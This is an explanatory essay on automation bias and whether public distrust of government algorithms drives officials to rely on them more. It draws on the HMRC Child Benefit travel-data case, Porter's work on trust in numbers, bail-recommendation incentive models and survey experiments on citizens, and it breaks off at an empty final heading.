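# Automation bias and public distrust of government algorithms: whether each feeds the other

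## The claimed cycle and the terms needed to follow it

Automation bias is a tendency to follow the output of an automated system, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. Psychologists documented it in aviation and healthcare before machine learning reached public administration. Government agencies now use algorithms (both simple matching rules and models that learn from data) in welfare, policing, immigration and criminal justice, and people dispute some of the resulting decisions. The spiral of mistrust is a claimed cycle linking these disputes to automation bias, in which disputed outputs lower public trust, officials under suspicion respond by relying more on the system, and more disputed outputs follow.

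Child Benefit in the United Kingdom provides an example. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants must live in the UK. In August 2025 HMRC began a large round of enquiries into claimants who seemed, from Home Office travel data, to have moved abroad. It suspended each payment as soon as it opened an enquiry.

Suppose an officer picks up one of these files in October. The claimant flew out of Belfast, and the data hold no return flight. The officer suspects that she flew back to Dublin and drove home across the land border. Newspapers are running stories about parents who lost their money for no good reason. The officer can override the flag, which means making a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. But if the claimant has emigrated, the officer will be responsible for the mistake. If the officer leaves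 the payment suspended and she turns out to be at home, the officer will still have followed the process. The officer is invented, but *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, documents both the gap in the data and the bad press.

### The four links

The spiral of mistrust generalises from that officer's position. It has four links:

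1. A disputed output lowers public trust.
2. Lower trust raises scrutiny and, with it, the risk of blame for officials.
3. Officials rely more on the system.
4. Heavier reliance leaves errors uncorrected and produces new disputes.

Link 3 is surprising because officials might just as easily back away from a tool that the press is attacking. The argument for it is that blame encourages defensive decision-making, in which officials choose the option that is easiest to justify afterwards instead of the one they judge best. A score can then give them reputational cover, meaning protection from blame for having followed it. Mechanical objectivity, Theodore Porter's term for the authority of impersonal rules and numbers, helps it do so.

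At HMRC the cycle started and then stopped. The National Audit Office found that public trust had suffered, with widespread media coverage and parliamentary scrutiny. But within two to four weeks of the first problems, HMRC had begun to restore human and documentary checks. It stopped opening new enquiries, checked suspended claimants against payroll tax records, and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. When it resumed in March 2026, it capped new cases at 50 a week.

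HMRC had increased its reliance on the travel data before anyone complained. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before contacting anyone, and dropped 12% of the matches. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, over 8,000 eligible claimants then had their payments suspended without warning. A staffing shortage can therefore increase an agency's reliance on data without any public distrust, and a test of link 3 has to rule that out. The audit covered HMRC's procedures, not individual claims, so it doesn't show whether officers became more timid about individual files during those weeks.

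### Automation bias and two other ways of going wrong

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the broadest recent summary of automation bias, describes two errors. People act on incorrect advice, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A benefits officer makes the first error by keeping an eligible family's payment suspended, and the second, an error of omission, by never looking at a claimant who did move to Spain but triggered no match. In welfare, at least, the spiral of mistrust mostly involves the first error, because a claimant whose payment should have stopped has no reason to complain, but in child protection a missed case can cause the scandal.

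Bengio and colleagues suggest that automation bias arises when people miss the cues that signal an error, think the system's judgment is better than their own, or prefer mental shortcuts. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated material with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Annotation is very different from deciding whether a family gets paid, and Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

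Fear of blame is missing from that list of causes. Research on automation bias has mostly attributed deference to laziness or excessive faith in machines, whereas the spiral of mistrust requires officials to defer out of fear. Some evidence even suggests that accountability makes officials defer less. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on erroneous algorithmic scores, cites a finding that social accountability reduces automation bias, and Bengio and colleagues list greater accountability among the proposed remedies. The spiral therefore depends largely on whether officials who expect criticism check cases more carefully or defer to the algorithm to avoid blame.

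Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice more readily than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it make a mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* treats it as the opposite of automation bias, using the type of task and the level of automation to indicate which is likely to dominate. If a public row over a faulty system mainly produces aversion among staff, the effect in link 3 is the opposite of the one claimed.

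Officials may also defer to the system in some cases and ignore it in others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call it selective adherence when people follow advice that matches their prior beliefs or stereotypes and discount other advice. They regard the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example. Average agreement rates can mislead here, because an officer who accepts every flag on a foreign-sounding name and dismisses most other flags will have an unremarkable overall rate.

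### Trust, reliance and the object of distrust

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system or institution will act competently and fairly. Reliance is a behaviour, how far a decision follows the system's output, whatever the person thinks of it. The two often go together, but not always. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

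Inside an agency, the reasons for this are often practical. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration cases for action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports, from documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, that officials must explain their decision when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office as saying that staff are free to accept or reject recommendations and have no targets for either. Both descriptions can be accurate, because officials who doubt a recommendation can be free to reject it even though accepting it is less work.

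Something similar seems to have happened in Polish job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into groups. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that clerks overrode the algorithm in just under 1 in 100 cases. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, though they also feared repercussions from supervisors. Only that fear resembles the motive in link 3. Lack of time would produce the same near-total agreement even if everybody trusted the government.

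The public can distrust the algorithm, the agency or the individual official. A Child Benefit claimant may think that travel data are a poor guide to where people live, that HMRC treats parents as suspects, or that the officer handling the file is prejudiced. Researchers ask about all three, but the answers are not interchangeable. Distrust of the algorithm gives officials a reason not to rely on it, since "the computer flagged it" is a weak defence once everyone knows that the computer is faulty. Distrust of the individual officer gives officials a reason to follow the algorithm, because an impersonal output helps them show that they did not favour anyone. Distrust of the agency could push its staff either way. For the cycle to continue, officials must believe that following the system will protect them even after the public has seen it fail, and a survey showing that people dislike the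 algorithm does not establish that officials believe this.

### Decision aids and full automation

A decision aid gives a score or recommendation, but a human formally decides. Under full automation, the output takes effect with no human decision in the individual case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the example of a spam filter removing an e-mail. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, algorithms in the most consequential areas of government mostly serve as decision aids. The distinction is less clear in practice than in law, because an official without the time, context or skills to judge a case may rubber-stamp the output, and some officials may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

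An aid may give a prediction, which estimates an outcome ("this claim is probably incorrect"), or a recommendation, which names an action ("suspend the payment"). An official who accepts the prediction can still refuse the action and, for example, telephone the claimant first. Human oversight, the requirement that a person can check, correct or stop an automated decision, depends on officials having this discretion and using it.

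IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, and that the department insists staff will make all decisions. A month earlier, the department told Parliament that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since reviewing a claim's accuracy is not a fraud referral. Still, the model affects who has to prove their eligibility and whose errors nobody looks for, even if a human signs every decision.

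### Why agreement does not prove bias

Officials who nearly always agree with a system may be deferring to it, or the system may nearly always be right. We can only tell which if we know when the advice was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled the AI advice, making it right three times in four, and asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. The table breaks down all 3,840 decisions.

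| | Advice followed | Advice rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 54.2% (appropriate reliance) | 20.8% (under-reliance) | 75% |
| Advice wrong | 15.3% (over-reliance) | 9.7% (appropriate override) | 25% |
| Total | 69.5% | 30.5% | 100% |

These participants agreed with the advice 69.5% of the time, so they often departed from it, but they were only slightly better than indiscriminate in choosing when to follow it. They followed about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice. When they overrode the advice, they introduced an error more than twice as often as they fixed one.

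The arithmetic is simple enough to write out. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that a person follows, and *b* the share of wrong advice that the person follows. Then

agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

correct decisions = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

If a system is right 75% of the time, an officer who catches every error (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) agrees with it in 75% of cases and decides every case correctly. An officer who accepts 75% of its recommendations at random (*a* = *b* = 0.75) has the same agreement rate but decides only 62.5% of cases correctly. If a system is right 95% of the time, an officer who agrees with it in 95% of cases could be deciding every case correctly. HMRC confirmed only 38% of the matches it investigated in the first rollout as ineligible, so officers who upheld 70% of those flags would have made many mistakes.

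Even a high *b* does not prove automation bias, because a person who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) addresses this by recording a first judgment before the advice appears. It defines over-reliance as starting with the right answer, receiving wrong advice and switching. Ordinary case files probably do not contain that first judgment.

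The car experiment complicates link 4 as well. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. Participants agreed with the AI 64.9% of the time in the plainest version and 74.1% in the fullest. Decisions that followed wrong advice went from 14.1% to 16.1% of all decisions, a difference too small to be sure of, while correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Heavier reliance can therefore leave more of a system's errors uncorrected while reducing errors overall. An agency might then face new disputes about its algorithm even as its decisions improved.

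### What different kinds of evidence can show

Survey experiments give randomly chosen citizens different accounts of a decision, so they can show that a disputed output causes a loss of trust, at least in an imagined case and on the day of the survey. Experiments on decision-makers let researchers plant wrong advice and fill in every cell of the table, but they can rarely reproduce a hostile press or a threatened career. Their participants are also often novices, as in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

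Court and agency records cover decisions made under real pressure, but they often don't show which decision was correct, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Interviews are the most direct way to learn about motives such as fear of blame, but people can report only what they notice and are willing to admit. Public inquiries can trace events from the first complaint onwards, but governments hold them into systems that failed badly, so a cycle that stopped early, as at HMRC, seldom gets one.

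Researchers have mostly studied the four links separately, measuring trust among citizens and reliance among people who use the systems. Even the research on officials was divided. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc observed that public administration scholars and psychologists who study automation had not been talking to each other about how officials treat algorithmic advice. A direct test of the spiral would follow one agency over time and measure whether officials' use of the same system, on similar cases, changed as public trust fell. Bengio and colleagues find little long-term research even on how sustained use of AI affects people's own judgment.

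## Theories of why distrusted officials might lean on an algorithm

The idea behind link 3, that officials under suspicion rely more on a system, is older than machine learning. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials and experts turn to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders do not trust their judgment. Porter sees heavy use of calculation as a sign of weakness, though people often see it as a sign that experts have taken over. Trusted officials can use their judgment without explaining it, but those under suspicion need a decision that anyone applying the same rules would have reached.

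Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, gives American accountants as an example. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the profession argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public should rely on accountants' opinions. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence, so they wanted standard categories. The accountants largely lost, and had to set up their own standards board to stop a government agency from dictating everything.

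### The Army Corps of Engineers

Porter's main example from government is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built flood defences and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone, according to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and rarely examined its calculations closely. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. Spending and opposition both grew afterwards.

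Electricity companies, which saw public dams as unfair competition, said the Corps had exaggerated the benefits by ignoring how power use varies over the day. Railways made similar complaints about canals. At congressional hearings, these opponents made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They seldom won, but Porter argues that their questions made the Corps' discretion very hard to defend.

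A dispute with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, did more damage. Both the Corps and the Bureau wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or through flood control, but the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid a repeat, the government moved towards uniform methods and recruited economists to apply them, which reduced the agencies' autonomy.

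When opponents attacked the Corps' numbers, it responded with more detailed ones. This only partly supports link 3. Porter's chapter treats the conflict between agencies as the crucial development, so public distrust was not the main pressure. Congress had also asked for figures before the worst disputes began. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) traces the Corps' early use of costs and benefits to river studies that Congress ordered in 1927.

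The Corps could also revise its own method, whereas a benefits officer can usually only accept a flag or override it. Opponents forced the Corps to spell out its calculations, which gave them a chance to find the mistakes. Link 4 requires errors to go uncorrected, and this history does not show that they did.

Distrust does not always lead to rules. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how accountants and actuaries in Victorian England resisted standard methods for insurance firms. Despite serious scandals, they persuaded the government to rely on their skill and on private understandings. They had enough standing to keep their discretion. If Porter is right, a scandal should push temporary benefits staff towards the algorithm more than it pushes judges.

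Officials may follow rules only on the surface. Porter notes that accountants make many hidden judgments while appearing to perform routine calculations. An official could likewise follow the algorithm selectively and still attribute every decision to it.

### From cost-benefit analysis to big data

In 2016 Rieder and Simon, in *Datatrust*, applied Porter's argument to big data. They suggest that officials who adhere to supposedly impartial numbers in a climate of distrust may be trying to shield themselves from public and judicial scrutiny. They connect big data to mechanical objectivity in four ways:

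- It automates more of the process, from collecting data to analysing them.
- It promises to reduce the need for theory and human expertise, and its software seems uniform and impersonal.
- It extends measurement to movements and behaviour that officials could not previously track.
- It offers predictions, so officials can apply the same mechanical approach to the future.

Rieder and Simon's example is the European Commission, whose authority citizens and national governments keep challenging. They consider it one of the most zealous users of numbers in politics. But the Commission documents they cite also promote big data as a source of growth and productivity, so it could have been enthusiastic for economic reasons. *Datatrust* is a short commentary and does not test one explanation against the other.

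The Corps could defend its figures by explaining them, but an agency may be unable to explain the output of a complex model. Rieder and Simon treat opacity as part of the appeal, since a process nobody can see into looks free of personal influence. That appearance may help the agency until someone disputes a decision and asks for the reason. Porter's argument therefore applies better to a simple points-based score than to a model that nobody in the agency understands.

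### Defensive decisions by individual officials

Porter, Rieder and Simon mostly explain why institutions adopt numbers. Link 3 also depends on individual officials following recommendations that seem wrong, and defensive decision-making is one reason they might. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) gives the example of a manager who has already decided what to do but hires consultants to take the blame if it goes wrong. An algorithm could serve the same purpose more cheaply.

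Pointing out an algorithm's error might help an official who trusts the algorithm too much. It would probably do less for an official who already suspects the error but follows the recommendation to avoid blame.

Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. Four in five admitted to at least one, and 17% said that at least half were defensive. The true figures may be higher, since people tend to under-report such behaviour and some senior managers may not have passed on the survey invitation.

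The survey's findings on where the fear comes from give the spiral less support. Managers reported more defensive decisions when their team responded to failure by looking for someone to blame. But the 327 managers who said that elected local government directly influenced their work reported about as many defensive decisions as the others. Of the examples managers gave, 35% concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% concerned giving in to superiors. Most managers did not consider legal consequences an important motive.

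The pressure that matters may therefore come more from inside the organisation than from the press. Public distrust could still have an effect if senior managers respond to it by looking for someone to blame, but they don't have to. The survey did not measure public distrust or cover algorithms, and its correlations cannot show what caused the defensive decisions. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), a later study, found that authentic leadership could make up for a lack of psychological safety, the sense that one can admit a mistake without punishment. A good manager might therefore keep a public scandal from making officials' decisions more timid.

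### When officials distrust citizens

The theories so far concern officials who fear the public's suspicion. Officials can also be suspicious of the public. Parviainen, Koski and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, treat institutional trust as a relationship that runs in both directions. Their institutional trust model has four parts:

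1. Policymakers trust or distrust automated systems.
2. Policymakers trust or distrust citizens.
3. Citizens trust or distrust automated systems.
4. Citizens trust or distrust policymakers and public institutions.

A government that suspects claimants of cheating may introduce automated checks, and people the checks wrongly accuse may then lose trust in the government. Senior officials make the decision to automate, possibly years before any scandal, and may be entirely confident in the technology, so this route to more automation does not depend on caseworkers being afraid.

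The evidence for this route is thin. Of the ten studies Parviainen and colleagues analysed, only one, by Ranerup and Henriksen, explicitly discussed distrust of citizens as a motive for automation. It quotes an official Swedish report that criticised the existing control system as "based on the notion that the majority cheat". Parviainen and colleagues take this as evidence that distrust drove automation, even though the report was objecting to that distrust. Under the new system, applicants no longer had to send in extensive documents, and officials became more confident in the applications they received. Automation may therefore have been partly an attempt to treat claimants with less suspicion.

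The model also allows for a reaction that would weaken link 1. Parviainen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who face procedures they cannot understand may compensate for feeling powerless by trusting the authorities too much. Officials could do the same with a system they do not understand. It is unclear how common this reaction is, because none of the ten studies measured trust in automation among vulnerable groups, the people most likely to depend on these systems. The model also does not specify how strongly each kind of trust affects the others, so it cannot predict whether a scandal will grow or fade.

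### Reputational cover as an incentive

Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, offers a more exact theory in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). The paper models a judge who decides whether a defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. If the judge asks for no money and the defendant then misses court or commits a new offence, the judge appears to have made a mistake, but an unnecessary detention stays hidden.

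Albright assumes that judges care only about damage to their reputations. In the model, a judge chooses the lenient option when

probability of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake ≤ probability of detention × perceived cost of detention

A recommendation could affect this choice by giving the judge information about the defendant's risk. If that were its only effect, it should change nothing when the judge already has the information. But a recommendation could also give judges reputational cover for a visible mistake. Judges who followed it can say that the legislature told them to, and some of the blame moves to whoever designed the recommendation. In Kentucky, where judges could already see the risk levels, Albright estimates that new lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which fits the reputational explanation.

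Going against a recommendation can also add blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail killed someone, partly because the low bail did not match the risk assessment. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build this into a model. In their notation, the judge releases a defendant when the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than

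*c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ)

Here *c*<sub>I</sub> is the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, *c*<sub>II</sub> is the cost of releasing someone who then behaves badly, and Δ is the additional cost of releasing that person against the algorithm's advice. The larger Δ is, the lower the risk must be before the judge will override a recommendation to detain. The judge may then ignore useful information from the courtroom that the algorithm didn't have, which is how errors go uncorrected in link 4.

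McLaughlin and Spiess expect the added blame to be larger for releases than for detentions, for the same reason as Albright. They give similar examples from other professions, such as a doctor who risks less by ordering an unnecessary test than by skipping one that the algorithm advised. Their model also implies that people with less experience, or less information about the case, will follow recommendations more, which would apply to the temporary staff at HMRC.

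Δ could also come from loss aversion, rather than only from fear of blame. In prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people give losses more weight than equal gains, relative to some reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the recommendation becomes the reference point, a judge will feel an additional loss after wrongly departing from it. This judge would behave the same way even if nobody else saw the recommendation. Court data showing that judges follow recommendations therefore do not prove that they want protection from blame. To test that, a researcher would have to vary whether outsiders can see the recommendation.

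### A worked example

In this invented example, a judge multiplies the risk that a defendant will fail to appear or will reoffend by the blame the judge would face for a visible failure. The judge releases the defendant if the result is below 2, the value assigned to the downside of detention. An algorithm's recommendation to release reduces the blame by 40%, while releasing a defendant against a recommendation to detain increases it by 20%. Public scrutiny then doubles the blame for a visible failure from 10 to 20.

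| Risk | Recommendation | Expected cost of release before scrutiny | Expected cost of release after scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | None | 3.0: detain | 6.0: detain |
| 0.30 | Release | 1.8: release | 3.6: detain |
| 0.15 | None | 1.5: release | 3.0: detain |
| 0.15 | Detain | 1.8: release | 3.6: detain |

Before the scrutiny, the judge follows the recommendation to release the defendant with a risk of 0.30. Afterwards, the judge would do so only if the recommendation removed more than two-thirds of the blame. The judge overrides the recommendation to detain the other defendant before the scrutiny but follows it afterwards. Scrutiny thus makes the judge more likely to follow harsh advice and less likely to follow lenient advice.

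The table also shows that a judge can agree with the algorithm more often without relying on it more. After the scrutiny, the judge would detain the defendant with a risk of 0.15 even without a recommendation. Court statistics would show the judge following more of the algorithm's harsh advice, but only because the judge has become more afraid of releasing people. The advice now affects a narrower range of cases. Before the scrutiny, a recommendation to detain changes the decision for risks between about 0.17 and 0.20, and afterwards only for risks between about 0.08 and 0.10. The algorithm's wrong recommendations to detain go uncorrected whether the judge is deferring to it or afraid of releasing people, but if fear is the cause, removing the algorithm would not bring back the lost releases.

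The result depends on which mistakes the public can see. Suppose scrutiny also doubles the penalty for detention, from 2 to 4, because newspapers start reporting on people who should not have been jailed. The judge then releases both defendants again, since 3.6 is less than 4.

Benefits work often resembles this second situation. A family whose payments have stopped can show payslips and school letters to a reporter. After coverage of wrongful suspensions, officers have more to fear from suspending payments, so they should be more likely to reject the system's flags. The incentive model predicts link 3 for benefits officers mainly when the public is angry about fraud. In child protection, where leaving a child in danger can cause a national scandal, scrutiny is more likely to make officials follow high-risk scores.

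The example also assumes that the recommendation gives as much protection after a scandal as before, which is doubtful if the scandal was about the algorithm. Albright's model requires only that judges expect protection. Survey experiments can test whether citizens actually give it.

### When the cycle amplifies itself

Even if distrust increases reliance, and reliance increases distrust, the result need not be a runaway spiral. Let *a* be the change in reliance that follows a one-point rise in distrust, and let *b* be the change in distrust that follows a one-point rise in reliance. A scandal raises distrust by an initial amount *s*. Reliance then changes by *as*, which changes distrust by a further *abs*, and so on:

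total change in distrust = *s* + *abs* + (*ab*)²*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *ab*)

The formula holds when *ab* is between −1 and 1. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, a scandal that initially raises distrust by 10 points adds 5 points of reliance, which add 2 more points of distrust. The next round adds 0.4 points, and distrust ends up 12.5 points higher, or 1.25 times the initial shock. If officials instead respond by relying less on the system, so that *a* = −0.5, the 5-point drop in reliance lowers distrust by 2 points, and distrust ends up about 8.3 points higher, or 0.83 times the shock.

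With effects of this size, the cycle makes a scandal somewhat worse and then stops. It doubles the shock when *ab* is 0.5. If *ab* is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and distrust keeps rising until something outside the formula stops it, such as a court ruling or officials already following every recommendation. If either *a* or *b* is zero, there is no cycle, however strong the other effect is.

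Reliance could also reduce distrust, if heavier reliance improves decisions overall, as it did in the car-price experiment. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | More reliance raises distrust (*b* = 0.4) | More reliance lowers distrust (*b* = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust raises reliance (*a* = 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Distrust lowers reliance (*a* = −0.5) | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The bottom-right cell describes a spiral of algorithm aversion, in which a scandal makes officials abandon a useful system, their decisions get worse, and people trust them even less. In an opinion poll, this could look much like the spiral of mistrust, but officials would override the algorithm more often as distrust rose, instead of less often.

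The worked example suggests another difficulty for the spiral of mistrust. When harsh mistakes stay hidden, as in bail, scrutiny can push officials to follow harsh advice (a positive *a*), but few people can prove that the advice was wrong, so little distrust may follow (a small *b*). Harsh mistakes that are easy to see, as in benefits, can produce plenty of distrust, but they also give officials more reason to avoid them, so *a* may be negative. Both effects are most likely to be positive when the public learns that a system is too harsh overall but cannot tell which official made which mistake. An audit that finds too many unnecessary detentions could do this by damaging trust in the courts without embarrassing any particular judge.

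### The rival prediction

Many people would expect distrust to make officials more careful with an algorithm, because they have just read about its errors, may have to justify their next decision, and will not want to be the person who trusted it again. On this view *a* is negative, and the cycle damps itself. Agencies can also respond by restoring human checks, as HMRC did, or by withdrawing the system. Parviainen and colleagues cite a count of more than 60 automated decision-making projects that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused.

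Those cancellations show that governments do back away from automation, but not how quickly they do so or what officials did beforehand. Officials might rely more on a system when complaints begin, while it still protects them, and drop it once the scandal grows too large. In that case *a* would change sign, and a study that began after the cancellation would miss the period when the spiral operated.

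Frightened officials may also do nothing. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, describes officials who avoid useful decisions, and sometimes don't act at all, because they fear personal losses. The effect depends on what happens to a case when nobody acts. Because HMRC suspended payments first, an officer who left a file alone was in effect following the travel data. If HMRC had kept paying until an officer confirmed the match, the same inaction would have protected the family's payments.

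## Survey experiments on citizens: trust and blame after an algorithm errs

The first two links of the spiral concern the public. They run from a disputed output to lower trust, and from lower trust to a greater risk of blame. Researchers have tested parts of both by giving people short accounts of government decisions that differ in only a few words, such as whether "an algorithm" or "a person" made a mistake. They assign the versions at random, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from those words.

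Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, and found that opinion on government use of algorithms was mixed to begin with.

### How one failure affects the reputation of other algorithms

In 2016 Arkansas used an algorithm to recalculate how many hours of home care its disabled residents would get. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 without any explanation. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) gave 205 people a short news article about the case. Some read that an algorithm had cut the hours, and others that a person had. Participants then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would miscalculate disability benefits in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

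Longoni and colleagues ran 13 such studies with 3,724 participants in total. They preregistered every study, recording their plans in advance. The table shows the average ratings from five of the comparisons.

| What participants read about | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
|---|---|---|
| Home care hours in Arkansas | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Universal Credit in the UK | 4.81 | 4.30 |
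| False fraud accusations in Michigan (participants with a technology background) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits in Michigan | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, with a note that the states' systems have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

In the first three rows, the gap is about 0.35 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. Across the studies, the gap ranged from about half a point to one point, except where researchers added something meant to remove it. Even a failure in Britain made Americans more wary of an algorithm in Arkansas than of an official there.

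Longoni and colleagues propose that people generalise more from an algorithm's error than from a human official's because they see algorithms as a uniform group. People tend to assume that one benefits algorithm is much like another, but they recognise that clerks differ. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as considerably more alike than human officials (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7), and this perception statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures. People who did well on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms generalised as much as people who did badly.

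The last row of the table is better evidence for this explanation, because there the researchers changed the perception instead of only measuring it. When participants read that different states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common, the gap almost disappeared. If people simply disliked algorithms, the gap should have remained.

A failure in Michigan could therefore cause trouble for officials in Ohio who had done nothing wrong. This extends link 1, because an agency could come under suspicion without a scandal of its own. But this suspicion is directed at the algorithm, so it gives the Ohio officials a reason to distance themselves from their own system rather than use it to deflect blame.

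### How much trust does a failure cost?

Longoni and colleagues also asked about trust in an agency. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person had failed to monitor and prevent child abuse for the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if that force also employed an algorithm or a person, respectively. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person, a very large difference.

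Not all of that difference should be attributed to the failure. Every participant had read about a failure, so nobody rated the Rhode Island police without it. Many people might object to an algorithm watching for child abuse even if no such algorithm had ever gone wrong. Participants' expectations of further errors also statistically accounted for only about a quarter of the gap in trust.

Participants who read about a failed algorithm were also less willing to apply for disability benefits, family assistance or consumer protection than those who read about a failed official. The differences were between half a point and one point out of 7, and participants' expectations of error again explained only 24–30% of them. The studies are good evidence that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but they don't measure how much the failure itself reduces trust.

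If the reluctance to apply is real, it could make the spiral harder to see. Someone who never applies for disability benefits has no decision to dispute, so complaints could fall while more people go without help. An agency that judged its system by the number of complaints would then think the system was improving.

### When human errors cost more

Waldman and Martin (2022) got what looks like the opposite result in *Governing algorithmic decisions*. They recruited 599 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person rated 30 short descriptions of public decisions about which potholes to fix, which schools to fund, where to send police patrols, which health services a patient gets and which prisoners to parole. One group of 305 read about human decision-makers, and the other 294 read about a computer program. The descriptions gave an error rate of between 10% and 50%, and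 participants showed how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate" on a slider running from −100 to +100.

People were more forgiving of errors by the program than of errors by human decision-makers. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the humans' legitimacy by 14.84 points and the program's by 10.80. An increase in the error rate from 10% to 50% would therefore reduce legitimacy by about 59 points for the humans and 43 for the program.

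The two sets of results can both be right because they answer different questions. Longoni and colleagues asked people to predict whether a different algorithm would fail, while Waldman and Martin asked them to judge a decision whose error rate they already knew. A woman in Ohio who reads that Michigan's algorithm miscalculated thousands of benefits might think the mistakes would have been more shameful if officials had made them by hand, since officials are supposed to know better. She might still expect Ohio's algorithm to get her own claim wrong. Moral outrage seems to behave more like judgments of legitimacy than like predictions of failure. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, which Longoni and colleagues cite, reports that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did.

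The distinction matters for the spiral because the two reactions give officials different incentives. If people are quicker to expect errors from algorithms, an agency protects its reputation by using fewer of them, but if people condemn human errors more, it does so by letting the algorithm decide.

A more recent experiment is closer to the first pattern. Coloumbe's *Public Opinion on Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which 8,000 people in Canada evaluated public services after errors by either public servants or AI. Participants reacted strongly and negatively when AI made the errors. They were indifferent to whether the errors were false positives, such as flagging an honest claimant, or false negatives, such as missing a fraudulent one.

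That indifference, which Coloumbe found for public services, bears on the incentive model, in which scrutiny pushes judges towards detention because wrongful releases are easier to see than wrongful detentions. If people care equally about both mistakes, the push towards harshness comes only from this difference in visibility, and publishing figures on wrongful detentions could offset it.

### Credit for human oversight

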